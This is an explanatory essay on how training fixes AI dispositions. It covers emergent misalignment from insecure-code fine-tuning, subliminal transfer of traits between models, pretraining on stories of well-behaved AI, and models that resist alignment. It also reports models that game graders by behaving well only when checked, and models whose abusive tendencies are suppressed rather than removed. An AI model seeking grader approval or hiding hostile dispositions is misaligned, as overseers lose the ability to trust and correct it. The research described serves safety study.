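In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the model seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as its code.

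An engineer looking for the source of the model's hostility to humans would probably search for hostile text and find none. OpenAI researchers later found that training such a model on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. This added training without erasing any, so the bad disposition may have been suppressed rather than removed.

In a study of subliminal learning, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that broke their formatting rules, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. Models that had learned to behave badly passed on the bad behaviour in the same way. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different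 starting weights.

This is a particular risk after a rollback because the restored copy and the version it replaces share the same starting weights. If engineers save time by retraining the restored copy on the replaced version's text, they may bring back the trait they wanted to remove, even if the text seems harmless.

Dispositions can also come from pretraining, before a model ever acts as an assistant. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding stories of well-behaved AI reduced the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 9 per cent. The difference shrank after later training but did not disappear. The models presumably could not have recited most of those stories, so their better conduct did not depend on recalling them, just as an adult's good manners can come from a childhood she can't remember.

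### Persistence in both directions

Dispositions that are hard to remove are safer from accidental loss if they are good, but harder to correct if they are bad. The evidence suggests that dispositions from later stages of training are often more fragile. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, first published in 2024, Jiaming Ji and colleagues found that it was easier to train models back towards an earlier checkpoint than forward to a later one. They also trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The models that had seen more positive examples turned negative faster at first. They compare this to a spring, which pulls back harder the further it is stretched. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

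Late training may therefore hide an earlier disposition without replacing it. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites a study that examined a model's internals after preference training had made it less abusive. The parts that promoted abusive language were still largely there, and the model had learned to bypass them. A developer who relies on late training to make a model considerate could lose the benefit through further training on something harmless. But if a model's considerateness comes from pretraining, someone who later tries to make it cruel may have to overcome the same tendency to return to an earlier disposition.

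Timing can't be the whole explanation, since the 53-point shift in support for immigration came after fine-tuning had already established the model's views. The training that produced the shift rewarded different answers without deleting anything, much as the household robot became less likely to return toys when the children stopped thanking it.

Reward-seeking may be especially hard to remove with more training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, explains that a model seeking the grader's approval behaves well whenever it thinks the grader wants good behaviour. Punishing it for a broken promise may teach it only that this grader checks promises. Rollback avoids this problem because it restores earlier weights directly instead of rewarding the model for appearing to have changed. But engineers would need a checkpoint from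 before the tendency developed, and would lose every good disposition the model had acquired since.
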